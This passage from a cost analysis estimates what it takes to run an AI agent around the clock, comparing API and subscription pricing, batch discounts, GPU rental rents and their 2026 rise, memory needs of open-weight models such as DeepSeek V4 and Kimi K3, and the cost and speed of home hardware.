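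At API prices, $200 would pay for about 21 hours of the nonstop workload on GPT-6.2 Astra or 27 hours on Fable 5.2. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance may get much more than that, because a company can set a generous cap if most customers stay well below it. But a flat rate works worst for the company when customers run agents nonstop. Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its Claude plans in August 2025, partly because some subscribers were running its coding agent around the clock.

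The caps make a subscription better suited to an agent that works in short bursts. The nonstop agent makes 120,000 model calls a month and would probably use up a personal plan's allowance early in each period, then have to stop or pay by the token. The light workload fits better, but on the cheaper models it costs so little through an API ($34 a month on GPT-6.2 Sol, for example) that a subscription would save nothing.

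A subscription may also not cover a backer's own scaffold. Kimi's *Model Pricing* describes the API as pay-as-you-go with no subscription plan, and treats the membership and the Kimi Code coding service as different products. Some large customers no longer have a flat rate and pay by the token instead. An OpenAI help page lists token prices for certain ChatGPT contracts, with GPT-6 Astra at the same $10, $1 and $50 as through the API.

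### Why batch discounts don't help

Many providers charge less for requests that can wait. Anthropic's batch service halves every price on its rate card, including that of cached input, and Moonshot charges 60% of its standard price. *Kimi K3*, a price page from the hosting company Doubleword, lists fresh input at $3 for an immediate answer, $2.15 for a delayed one and $1.50 for one that may take up to 24 hours.

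An agent can rarely use these discounts because the model has to see the result of its last command before it can choose the next. If every answer took an hour, the agent would complete 24 turns a day instead of 4,000. If every answer took the full 24 hours, those 4,000 turns would take almost 11 years.

The wait can also make each turn more expensive. An ordinary turn in the worked example costs about 5 cents. If the cache expires before a batch request runs, all 64,000 input tokens are billed at the uncached price, and the turn costs nearly 17 cents even with the half-price batch discount. Batch prices suit independent jobs that an agent hands off, such as sorting ten thousand documents. DeepSeek's off-peak discount is more useful for the agent's own loop because the model answers as quickly as usual.

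### How the estimates compare with reported bills

In early 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis said on the *All-In* podcast that each of his agents cost $300 a day. That is $9,000 a month or about $110,000 a year, and 46% more than the $205 a day in the worked example.

Longer contexts could account for the whole gap. At $5, $0.50 and $25, an agent with the pace and context length that Zhu and colleagues recorded would cost about $364 a day, or about $295 without the cache misses that occurred while the developers were away. Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* also gives these as the June 2026 prices of Claude Opus 4.8.

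A much less busy agent with poor caching could run up the same $300 bill, since at full input prices that amount pays for only five and a half hours of the nonstop workload. Subagents, retries and a more expensive model could also raise the bill, and these causes can't be distinguished from a daily total without token counts. Calacanis's figure therefore shows that the size of the estimate is realistic, but it doesn't confirm the assumptions behind it.

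More detailed bills are both above and below the estimate. The agent that an Anthropic engineer used to build a music production program cost $31 an hour, compared with $8.54 an hour in the worked example. That job was short and intensive, and few backers would pay more than $22,000 to sustain that rate for a month. The two Claude Code sessions recorded in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* would have cost about $150 a day at the worked example's prices, including the surcharge for cache storage. That is nearly three quarters of the nonstop agent's daily cost.

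SemiAnalysis paid an average of about $1 per million tokens for its analysts' agents, compared with 79 cents in the worked example. At the firm's average price, the nonstop workload would cost $7,740 a month, about a quarter more than the example's estimate.

Good public figures are scarce, partly because many companies don't have them. In a July 2026 survey of 170 companies with more than 100 employees, VentureBeat found that only 47% rigorously tracked what their AI computing cost and what it earned.

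Bills from early 2026 are also a poor guide to what a backer has to pay now. The $364-a-day agent in the comparison above would cost about $313 a day on Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model than any on sale when Calacanis spoke. The same tokens would cost a little over $6 a day on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

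## What does it cost to run an open-weight model on rented GPUs?

At November 2026 rents, running a small model on one consumer GPU costs about $300 to $500 a month. A model at or near the level defined here as capable needs a server with eight data-centre GPUs, which costs roughly $26,000 to $63,000 a month. Most of the difference comes from the extra memory that larger models need.

### How much memory a model needs

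A model needs memory for its parameters and for the key-value cache of the agent's context:

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + context tokens × cache per token

The serving software also needs a few gigabytes of working space. Large open-weight models now often store most of their parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. DeepSeek trained its V4 models to work at that precision in the last stage of training (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

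A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. The nonstop agent's context grows to 112,500 tokens before the scaffold compacts it, which requires another 14 GB if the model's cache takes 128 KB per token, as Llama 3.1 8B's does. The total of about 29 GB barely fits on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB. A 24 GB card such as the older RTX 3090 has room for at most 70,000 tokens of context, so the scaffold would have to compact sooner. The H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB, has room for about 500,000 tokens.

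The parameters of the largest models take up nearly all of the memory that one agent needs. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up 800 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The files are larger because DeepSeek stores only part of the model at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8, and because 4-bit formats add a scaling factor for each small group of numbers. Spheron, a GPU rental company, gives their size as about 865 GB. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the developers of a widely used program for serving models, gives about 960 GB. Either size fits on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which have 192 GB each. By Spheron's figures, that leaves about 670 GB for context.

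One agent needs very little of that. DeepSeek redesigned how V4 Pro stores its context, so a million tokens take up a tenth of the space they needed in V3.2. In a set-up that NVIDIA describes for a newer version of V4 Pro, the leftover GPU memory holds about 3.1 million tokens, or 27 times the nonstop agent's longest context.

Eight H200s, with 1,128 GB of memory, can also hold V4 Pro, but the guides differ on how much context will fit alongside it. vLLM's guide allows 800,000 tokens. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* allows 86,016, which would force the nonstop agent to compact its context earlier than usual. The hosting company Lambda lists a B200 server as the minimum. An H200 server is a reasonable choice for a single agent, but the backer may have to experiment with the software settings.

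V4 Pro needs all this memory even though it uses only 49 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Each token therefore takes little computation, but the next one may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

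Kimi K3 takes the same design further, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which it uses 16 per token. The formula gives 1,400 GB, which would just fit on eight B200s, but Hyperstack, another rental company, measured the downloaded files at 1,561 GB, 25 GB more than eight B200s hold. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives 16 B200s as the minimum for that generation of chips and says the model "can barely fit" on one server of eight B300s. But each B300 has 288 GB, so Spheron calculates that such a server would have 743 GB to spare. vLLM's warning probably allows for working space and for the contexts of many simultaneous users. Runpod, which rents out these servers, recommends a single one for testing agents and for serving a few users at a time.

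Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, is the same size as K3. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training after the initial stage. The formula therefore gives 1,400 GB again, and the real files should take up about 1,560 GB if Moonshot stores both models in the same format. The model uses about 104 billion parameters per token, according to the Chinese technology news article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Moonshot also replaced some of K3's attention layers with sparse ones, which reduce the computing resources that long contexts need. Neither the per-token figure nor the sparse layers change the number of GPUs needed to hold the parameters.

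A backer who cannot get B300s can spread K3 over several older servers. The documentation for SGLang, another serving program, calls for two servers with eight B200s or H200s each, or four servers with eight H100s each. Hyperstack ran K3 with its full million-token context on 32 H100s in July 2026. The servers need a very fast network between them, so a backer can't simply combine cheap machines from different owners. vLLM's hardware guide specifies InfiniBand, a type of network used in supercomputers.

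### From hourly rents to monthly bills

An average month has 730 hours, so one H100 at $2.74 an hour costs $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. On a server with eight GPUs, each extra dollar per GPU-hour adds $5,840 a month.

The table gives a low and a high bill for each machine. The low rents are the cheapest listings from the rental services RunPod and Vast.ai in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, collected on 14 November. The exception is the H200, for which the low rent is DigitalOcean's list price. The high rents are index prices for 28 November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The index does not cover the RTX 5090, so that card's high rent is the typical Vast.ai price. V4-Flash is a smaller DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters, which take up 142 GB at 4 bits each.

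| Model | Machine | Rent per GPU-hour | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | One RTX 5090 | $0.40–0.67 | $294–488 | $3,530–5,860 |
| 30 billion parameters | One H100 | $2.14–2.95 | $1,560–2,150 | $18,700–25,800 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Two H200s | $4.47–6.88 | $6,530–10,000 | $78,300–121,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Eight H200s | $4.47–6.88 | $26,100–40,200 | $313,000–482,000 |
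| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Eight B200s | $5.98–9.52 | $34,900–55,600 | $419,000–667,000 |
| Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro | Eight B300s | $6.94–10.85 | $40,500–63,400 | $486,000–760,000 |

The low figures for the B200 and B300 are eight times the price of a single GPU, and a backer may not find a complete eight-GPU server at that price. The high figures are closer to what a backer should budget for.

Older chips do not make K3 cheaper to run. At the 28 November index prices, 32 H100s would cost $68,900 a month, 16 H200s $80,400 and 16 B200s $111,200, all more than eight B300s. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost less in July, at $46,700 a month, but that was at a rate of only $2 per GPU per hour.

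These bills are the same for both reference workloads because the rent does not depend on how many tokens the agent uses. Eight B300s at the high rent cost about 17 times as much as running the nonstop workload on K3 through Moonshot's API, and more than 800 times as much as running the light workload that way, although several agents could share the server. A backer could cut the light workload's bill to about $2,640 a month, plus storage for the files, by renting the server for an hour a day. At the nonstop agent's pace, the 80 daily turns take 29 minutes, which leaves half an hour to load the model. However, the agent would be active only once a day instead of several times an hour.

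Speed should not be a problem for one agent. vLLM measured K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GB300s, which are B300s built into a larger system. At that speed, the model writes the 500 tokens of a typical turn in just over four seconds, and the nonstop agent has 21.6 seconds per turn. That wide margin leaves room for a smaller, slower machine.

Newer chips matter more to a company that serves many customers than to someone running a single agent. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 systems handle up to 80 times as much K3 agent traffic per megawatt as H200 servers, and up to 15 times as much V4 Pro traffic. Both figures are NVIDIA's best cases for its own newer product. A single agent cannot use the extra capacity, so the best choice for its backer is the cheapest machine that holds the model and responds quickly enough.

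### Why published rents disagree

For each GPU in the table, the high rent is 38 to 66% above the low one. Some of that gap reflects real differences between sellers, but some arises because publishers measure different things.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of H100 GPU rental prices from mid-October. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. Renting one H100 all month would cost $2,000 at the first price and $2,580 at the second.

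The completed-rental index covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, and gives more weight to larger rentals. Large customers can usually negotiate lower prices, which lowers the index. Someone who rents one server through a website will probably pay closer to the advertised price.

The average rental price also depends on which sellers it includes. In 2025, small providers cut their prices while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left theirs largely unchanged, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by TrendForce. Including those four companies can therefore make the average much higher.

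Indexes also differ in how they handle suspect or missing prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes rejecting any implausibly large jump and reusing the last accepted price when a source is missing. Rejecting jumps keeps errors out but could delay the index's response to a genuine spike. SemiAnalysis adds survey data on contract prices for the H100 only, so its H100 and B200 indexes are built slightly differently.

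Raw listings have no such protection. On 3 December, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live* showed one type of H200 at 50 cents an hour on RunPod, 86% below its usual price. A backer could not count on renting eight of them for a month at that rate. The "typical" Vast.ai price for a B300 in overfeed.news' November data came from a single offer.

EconoTimes does not name the publisher of the indexes in either article, so its October and November H100 figures may come from different series. Either figure is good enough for a budget, but the difference between them is weak evidence of a trend.

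### Spot, on-demand and contract prices

Providers rent out GPUs in three main ways. With spot rental, the provider offers idle capacity at a discount but can take it back at short notice. On-demand rental costs more, but customers can normally keep the machine as long as they keep paying. With a contract, customers commit to months or years in return for guaranteed access, usually at a lower rate than on-demand.

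Marketplaces and "community" services, which rent out independent owners' machines, are another source of cheap capacity, but these machines may also become unavailable. On 3 December, RunPod charged 16 cents an hour for a 24 GB RTX A5000 from its community service and 27 cents on demand, or $117 and $197 over a month, according to *Cloud GPU Rental Live*.

An agent can survive an interruption if its scaffold runs on a separate server or saves its files elsewhere. The backer then only has to start the model on another machine. Downloading K3's files takes about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, and in Hyperstack's test the model was working 11 minutes after the software started. One such interruption a day would stop the agent for about 2% of the time.

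The bigger risk is that no replacement is available. Vast.ai had 39 offers for an RTX 5090 on 14 November but only one for a B300. An agent running a small model could therefore move to another machine within minutes, but one that depends on K3.1 Pro might have to wait or switch to an API.

A contract removes that risk but requires a much larger commitment, and it did not always save money in 2026. Citing Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand rental because companies were paying extra to secure future access. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* (gmays). At the 28 November price, eight B300s would cost $2.3 million over three years.

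On-demand rental suits most backers better because they can stop paying at any time. But it exposes them to price increases, and prices rose a lot in 2026.

### The rise in rents during 2026

Ornn, which publishes the Ornn Compute Price Index, has the most detailed figures. Its data showed that from the start of 2026 to late October, rental prices rose about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100.

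Much of the B200's price increase came in six weeks. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, reported that Ornn's B200 price rose 114%, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in April. Over the same period, the B200's premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15. For the same shortage, the summary by gmays gives a smaller increase of 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08, for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

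Renting eight B200s would have cost $13,500 a month at Ornn's early March price and $28,900 at its April price. At EconoTimes' price for 28 November, it would cost $55,600. The November figure may come from a different index, so the fourfold increase is only approximate. Even so, a backer who had set aside a year's rent at the March price would have run out well before the year ended.

The H100's rental price started rising earlier. Parameter, a financial news site, reported an increase from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by the spring of 2026. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, which compiles contract prices by surveying providers and buyers, compared renting a cluster of GPUs to buying drugs.

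Rental prices can also move sharply within a week. In the week to 28 November, H200 prices rose 14.7% and B200 prices rose 4.7%, while B300 prices fell 5.7%. The H200 increase would add more than $5,000 to the monthly cost of renting an eight-H200 server.

One explanation for the rise, from Tunguz, is demand from new models. He found that every major release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 prices, and he argues that newer models with longer contexts need the B200's larger memory. The timing alone is weak evidence, because major releases were so frequent that almost any jump would have been close to one. The memory argument does fit Ornn's figures, though, in which the price of the 80 GB H100 rose far less than the prices of the two GPUs with more memory.

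Other explanations concern supply. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a lender's blog post, argues that Nvidia had committed its Blackwell production to the largest cloud companies until mid-2026, leaving little for anyone else. Parameter puts the planned AI spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $700 billion for the year. Longer contracts like CoreWeave's would have worsened the shortage for hourly renters by keeping GPUs off the on-demand market.

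The same blog post blames the rising cost of memory, network equipment and power infrastructure, which makes new GPU servers more expensive to build. Hetzner gave a similar reason for raising its prices on servers without GPUs, which supports this part of the argument. But component costs can hardly explain why B200 rents doubled in six weeks. A sudden shortage of machines is a more likely cause.

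### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A backer who pays for a server can run an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, but it won't be the best model on the market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

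On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These gaps are typical of recent years. Of the earlier models Raschka lists, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days.

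The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag with its own index, averaging four months since January 2026. DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. All of these figures may understate how far open models trail the most advanced AI because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

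Three months is a substantial gap when capability is growing this fast. If the lags on Raschka's index also apply to METR's time horizons, which double roughly every 3.6 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as K3.1 Pro can and about three times as long as Ergo can.

The lag matters less for a fixed level of capability. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4 Pro outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which meets the definition of capable used here. K3.1 Pro is well past it. V4-Flash matched V4 Pro on several agent benchmarks but did worse on the hardest tasks. A 30-billion-parameter model is about a tenth of V4-Flash's size and probably falls short, so the $300 to $500 bill is for a much weaker agent than the others in the table.

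How K3.1 Pro compares with closed models depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on a separate index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. It did less well on Agent Arena, which uses more than 17,500 of its sessions with real users and tracks signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. There it ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to 问舟. The lower ranking may be the better guide for a backer who wants an agent to work unattended, because nobody would be there to correct errors such as failed commands and misunderstood instructions.

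## What does it cost on hardware bought for the home or office?

At late-2026 prices, a desktop machine that can run an open-weight model around the clock costs about $130 to $650 a month over three years, including electricity. Most of that is the purchase price. The cheaper machines can keep up with the nonstop workload, but only with models that probably don't meet this report's definition of capable.

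### The formula

monthly cost = purchase price ÷ months of service + average power in kilowatts × 730 hours × price per kilowatt-hour

A machine that draws 500 watts around the clock uses 365 kilowatt-hours a month, which cost about $55 at 15 cents each. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) uses a price of 12 cents for American businesses and gives about 27 cents for European ones. At those prices, the monthly bill would be $44 or $99.

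The table assumes 36 months of service and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Totals are rounded after adding.

| Machine | Memory for the model | Price | Purchase, per month | Power | Electricity, per month | Total per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | 128 GB | $3,999 | $111 | 150 W | $16 | $128 | $1,530 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | $4,699 | $131 | 200 W | $22 | $152 | $1,830 |
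| Gaming PC with RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $8,600 | $239 | 500 W | $55 | $294 | $3,520 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | $10,800 | $300 | 300 W | $33 | $333 | $3,990 |
| Workstation with RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | $18,000 | $500 | 700 W | $77 | $577 | $6,920 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | $22,299 | $619 | 300 W | $33 | $652 | $7,830 |

The cheapest RTX 5090 at the retailer Newegg cost $6,599 on 15 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The RTX Pro 6000, Nvidia's workstation card, cost $16,000 in September, according to Parvez (2026) in *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers*. The rows for both cards add an assumed $2,000 for the rest of the computer. The Halo and the Spark are small desktop computers, and their May prices come from AMD's *Go From Idea to Workflow in Minutes*. The larger Mac's price comes from TechRadar's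 *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The smaller Mac's price follows from a comparison by Udinmwen (2026) in *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*.

The power figures are rougher. One RTX 5090 drew up to 390 watts in Knoop and Holtmann's tests. *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000* (Darth Sahara, 2026) lists the RTX Pro 6000 as a 600-watt card. The table includes about 100 watts for the rest of each computer. The figures for the Spark and the Macs are assumptions, but doubling them would add only $22 to $33 a month.

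The Halo, the Spark and the Macs have unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the GPU share. It is slower than the memory on a high-end graphics card but much cheaper. The Halo costs $31 per gigabyte and the Macs $42 to $44. For the graphics cards alone, the cost per gigabyte is $167 for the RTX Pro 6000 and $206 for the RTX 5090.

The machine's lifespan affects the monthly cost more than electricity does. The gaming PC would cost $413 a month if it lasted two years, $294 if it lasted three, and $198 if it lasted five. The formula assumes the machine has no resale value, but a backer who sold the gaming PC for half its price after three years would bring the cost down to $174 a month. The formula also leaves out repairs, and a backer whose card failed out of warranty would have to replace it at the market price at the time.

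### How the memory shortage raised prices

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. Its price reached $4,288 earlier in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026), and $5,090 by the start of September, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*. It rose another 30% by mid-November. Spread over three years, the increase since launch adds $128 a month to the cost of the gaming PC.

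The RTX Pro 6000 has also risen in price. It cost $8,565 at launch in March 2025 and $13,250 in June 2026, according to Gizchina's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* (2026). Nvidia raised the price to $16,000 in August. The total increase since launch adds $207 a month.

Other graphics cards have also become more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that prices rose 35% in three months. TechSpot records the cheapest in-stock card of each type in each of ten countries, so many buyers pay more.

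Sellers mostly attribute the price increases to a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres are buying in large quantities. The card makers Asus and Gigabyte cited the shortage when they raised prices in January, according to The Next Web, and later raised them again. TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000* gives the same explanation for Nvidia's increases. But higher production costs probably explain only part of the increases. Gizchina, citing Tom's Hardware, attributes only 8% to manufacturing costs in its account of the June increase, which suggests that Nvidia could charge more because buyers had few alternatives.

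The effect of memory on price is clearest in Apple's machines. Going from 256 GB to 512 GB of memory adds $11,500 to the price of a Mac Studio, which is more than the price of a second 256 GB machine. TechRadar calculates that Apple's memory upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025. *Here's why Apple's Mac Studio has become so expensive* (Dent, 2026) attributes much, but not all, of the price increase to memory and storage.

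The shortage also makes purchases less certain. The Next Web describes a buyer who ordered an RTX 5090 for $4,429 through Nvidia's marketplace. Asus told Nvidia that it could no longer supply the card at that price, and the order was cancelled. The same card was later listed at $4,982. The May prices for the Halo and the Spark may be out of date for the same reason.

Rising prices help anyone who already owns a machine, because its resale value rises too. They may also explain why the gaming PC's $294 a month is no lower than the cheapest rent for the same card. Many owners who rent out RTX 5090s probably bought them before the price tripled. But a backer who buys at the top of the market could see the machine lose much of its value when the shortage ends.

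### Can each machine keep up?

The nonstop agent takes a turn every 21.6 seconds. In that time the model has to read 1,500 fresh tokens and write 500, and the agent's tools have to run:

model time per turn = 1,500 ÷ reading speed + 500 ÷ writing speed

Cached input, the largest charge in the API worked example, has no separate price on an owned machine, which can keep the agent's key-value cache in memory for as long as it stays on. The cache still uses memory, however, and the model generates text more slowly as the context grows.

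A model that wrote without pause would need only 23 tokens a second. If tools take up half of each turn, the machine needs to be about twice as fast. The speeds below come from Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026), which compared its own benchmarks of Nvidia cards with a Reddit user's results for Apple's M5 Max chip. The Reddit user tested the chip in a laptop with 128 GB of memory, but Apple also sells the chip in the Mac Studio.

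| Machine | Model | Context | Reading, tokens/s | Writing, tokens/s | Model time per turn | Left for tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | about 27 billion parameters | 32,000 | 2,297 | 44.7 | 11.8 s | 9.8 s |
| M5 Max | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | 591 | 14.9 | 36.1 s | none |
| M5 Max | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 32,000 | 1,068 | 54.9 | 10.5 s | 11.1 s |
| M5 Max | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 64,000 | 1,432 | 48.2 | 11.4 s | 10.2 s |
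| RTX Pro 6000 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 32,000 | 2,582 | 91.3 | 6.1 s | 15.5 s |
| RTX Pro 6000 | gpt-oss-120b | 32,000 | 5,000 | 178.5 | 3.1 s | 18.5 s |

Most of these combinations are fast enough. The RTX 5090's 11.8 seconds per turn is almost the same as the 11.5 seconds that commercial models took in the developers' logs collected by Zhu and colleagues. The smaller model's failure on the M5 Max looks odd beside the larger one's success, but it has a simple explanation. Because the machine reads the parameters in use again for every token, memory speed sets a limit:

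maximum writing speed = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

The M5 Max can read 614 GB a second. Qwen3.5-27B needs all 26 GB of its parameters read for every token, so its limit is 23.6 tokens a second. The Reddit user measured that speed with a short context. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters per token, or about 5.7 GB, so its limit is 108 tokens a second. It reached 66 with a short context. Software can keep a model well below its limit. SomeOddCodeGuy, in *A New Toy*, measured 68 tokens a second on an M5 Max with a model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, and suspected that the software did not yet make full use of the new chip.

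**The gaming PC** is fast enough but has little memory. In Hardware Corner's test, the RTX 5090 could not load a 64,000-token context, and the nonstop agent's context averages 62,500 tokens and grows to 112,500. Knoop and Holtmann also could not fit 64,000 tokens on one card with OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model, although they required room for four simultaneous requests. Based on the memory arithmetic for rented GPUs, a 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter should just fit with the full context. It would be safer to have the scaffold compact the context at about 32,000 tokens.

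**The workstation** handles the nonstop workload comfortably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs about 78 GB with its full context of 256,000 tokens, so it fits on the 96 GB card. If the agent loses its cache, rereading 62,500 tokens would take about 24 seconds at the card's measured reading speed, compared with nearly a minute on the M5 Max.

**The Halo and the Spark** can hold the same 120-billion-parameter models, but they generate text more slowly. In Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio*, the older M4 Max generated text on gpt-oss-120b 1.5 times as fast as the Spark's chip and 1.6 times as fast as the Halo's. The Spark's chip processed input the fastest of the three, which would help an agent that opens many web pages.

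AMD's cost estimate assumes that the Halo writes 36 tokens a second, according to Wccftech. At that speed, the model would take 14 seconds to write the turn's 500 tokens, leaving under 8 seconds for reading and tools. Long contexts could make it too slow. On the M5 Max, Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 39% more slowly with 64,000 tokens of context than with 4,000. If the Halo writes 36 tokens a second with short contexts and slows by the same share with long ones, writing alone would take 23 seconds, longer than the whole turn. A smaller mixture-of-experts model would probably be fast enough, but less capable.

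The light workload is easy for all of these machines, since its turns average one every 18 minutes.

### What it takes to run a capable model

None of the models in the speed table clearly meets the definition of capable used here. DeepSeek V4-Flash comes closer, but its 142 GB of parameters are too much for a 128 GB machine. They fit in the 256 GB Mac Studio, whose $333 a month is the lowest bill in the table for a model near the required level. AMD also lists a 192 GB Halo for models of up to 300 billion parameters. It should hold V4-Flash, though its writing speed is doubtful.

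The 512 GB Mac Studio can hold larger models but runs them slowly. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports that on its predecessor, the M3 Ultra, also with 512 GB, GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, generated up to 17 tokens a second and Kimi K3 up to 3. K3's files are three times the size of the machine's memory, so the tester must have compressed the model much further or read part of it from disk.

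Apple (2026) gives the M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth as 1.2 TB a second, 50% more than its predecessor's. If writing speed rose in proportion, GLM-5.2 would write about 25 tokens a second and take 20 of the 21.6 seconds available for each turn to write its part. The nonstop agent would fall behind whenever a tool took more than about 1.6 seconds. Even K3, at 3 tokens a second, could handle the light workload's output, because writing 80 turns would take under four hours a day.

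Owners can also link several Mac Studios. Two 512 GB machines have enough memory for V4 Pro and cost $44,600, or about $1,300 a month with electricity. Renting a server for the same model costs at least $26,100 a month, but the Macs would be far slower. V4 Pro uses about 26 GB of parameters per token, so the M5 Ultra's bandwidth limits it to about 45 tokens a second. The M5 Max reached 61% of its own bandwidth limit with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. At the same percentage, V4 Pro would write about 28 tokens a second, which is barely enough for the nonstop agent.

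Kimi K3.1 Pro would need four 512 GB machines, costing $89,200, if its files are the same size as K3's. It uses roughly 58 GB of parameters per token, which limits it to a theoretical maximum of 21 tokens a second, too slow for the nonstop workload. These estimates assume that the linked machines work one after another, each handling some of the model's layers. Software that splits every layer across the machines could be faster if the connection between them is fast enough.

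### AMD's $16.20 for electricity

AMD's *Agent Computers* (2026) promotes the Halo as a machine that the owner buys once and then runs for about $16.20 a month in electricity. AMD sells the machine, but its electricity estimate is sound. Drawing a constant 150 watts for a 30-day month costs exactly $16.20 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. ServeTheHome's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Developer System Review AMD Goes for Local AI* measured peaks generally between 98 and 144 watts at the outlet, although some were higher, so an average of 150 watts is a cautious assumption.

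The rest of the estimate is less useful to a backer. AMD says the Halo can process about 6 million tokens a day, but a machine that writes 36 tokens a second produces only 3.1 million, so AMD's total probably includes text the model reads. The nonstop agent reads and writes 8 million new tokens a day, which is more than AMD's total. The $16.20 is an eighth of the Halo's monthly cost including the purchase price.

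A machine with a lower power rating can still use more energy on a given job if it takes longer to finish. Tom's Hardware had three machines do the same work with gpt-oss-120b, reading 2,048 tokens on top of a 32,768-token context and then writing 1,024. The Spark's chip used less energy than the M4 Max because it read the text much faster, and the M4 Max used less than the Halo's chip.

On the light workload, the Halo's electricity would cost under $2 a month if it worked for half an hour a day, since it draws 11 to 13 watts when idle. But the total would fall only from $128 to about $113, because the purchase price stays the same.

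### Why some studies find almost no cost

In a January 2026 study, Knoop and Holtmann report electricity costs of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens on home graphics cards. They tested three Nvidia Blackwell cards, the RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5090, singly and in pairs, using four open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The tests covered 79 combinations of card, number format, context length and workload. They measured power use with sensors on the cards and divided the energy used by the number of tokens generated.

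The low costs come from a workload of short requests, each with 128 to 512 tokens of input, that arrived 32 to 256 at a time. A GPU that serves many requests together reads the model's parameters once to generate a token for every request. With 128 requests at once, an RTX 5090 running the 8-billion-parameter model drew 309 watts and generated about 6,800 tokens a second. The 128 requests shared that electricity, though each received only 53 tokens a second.

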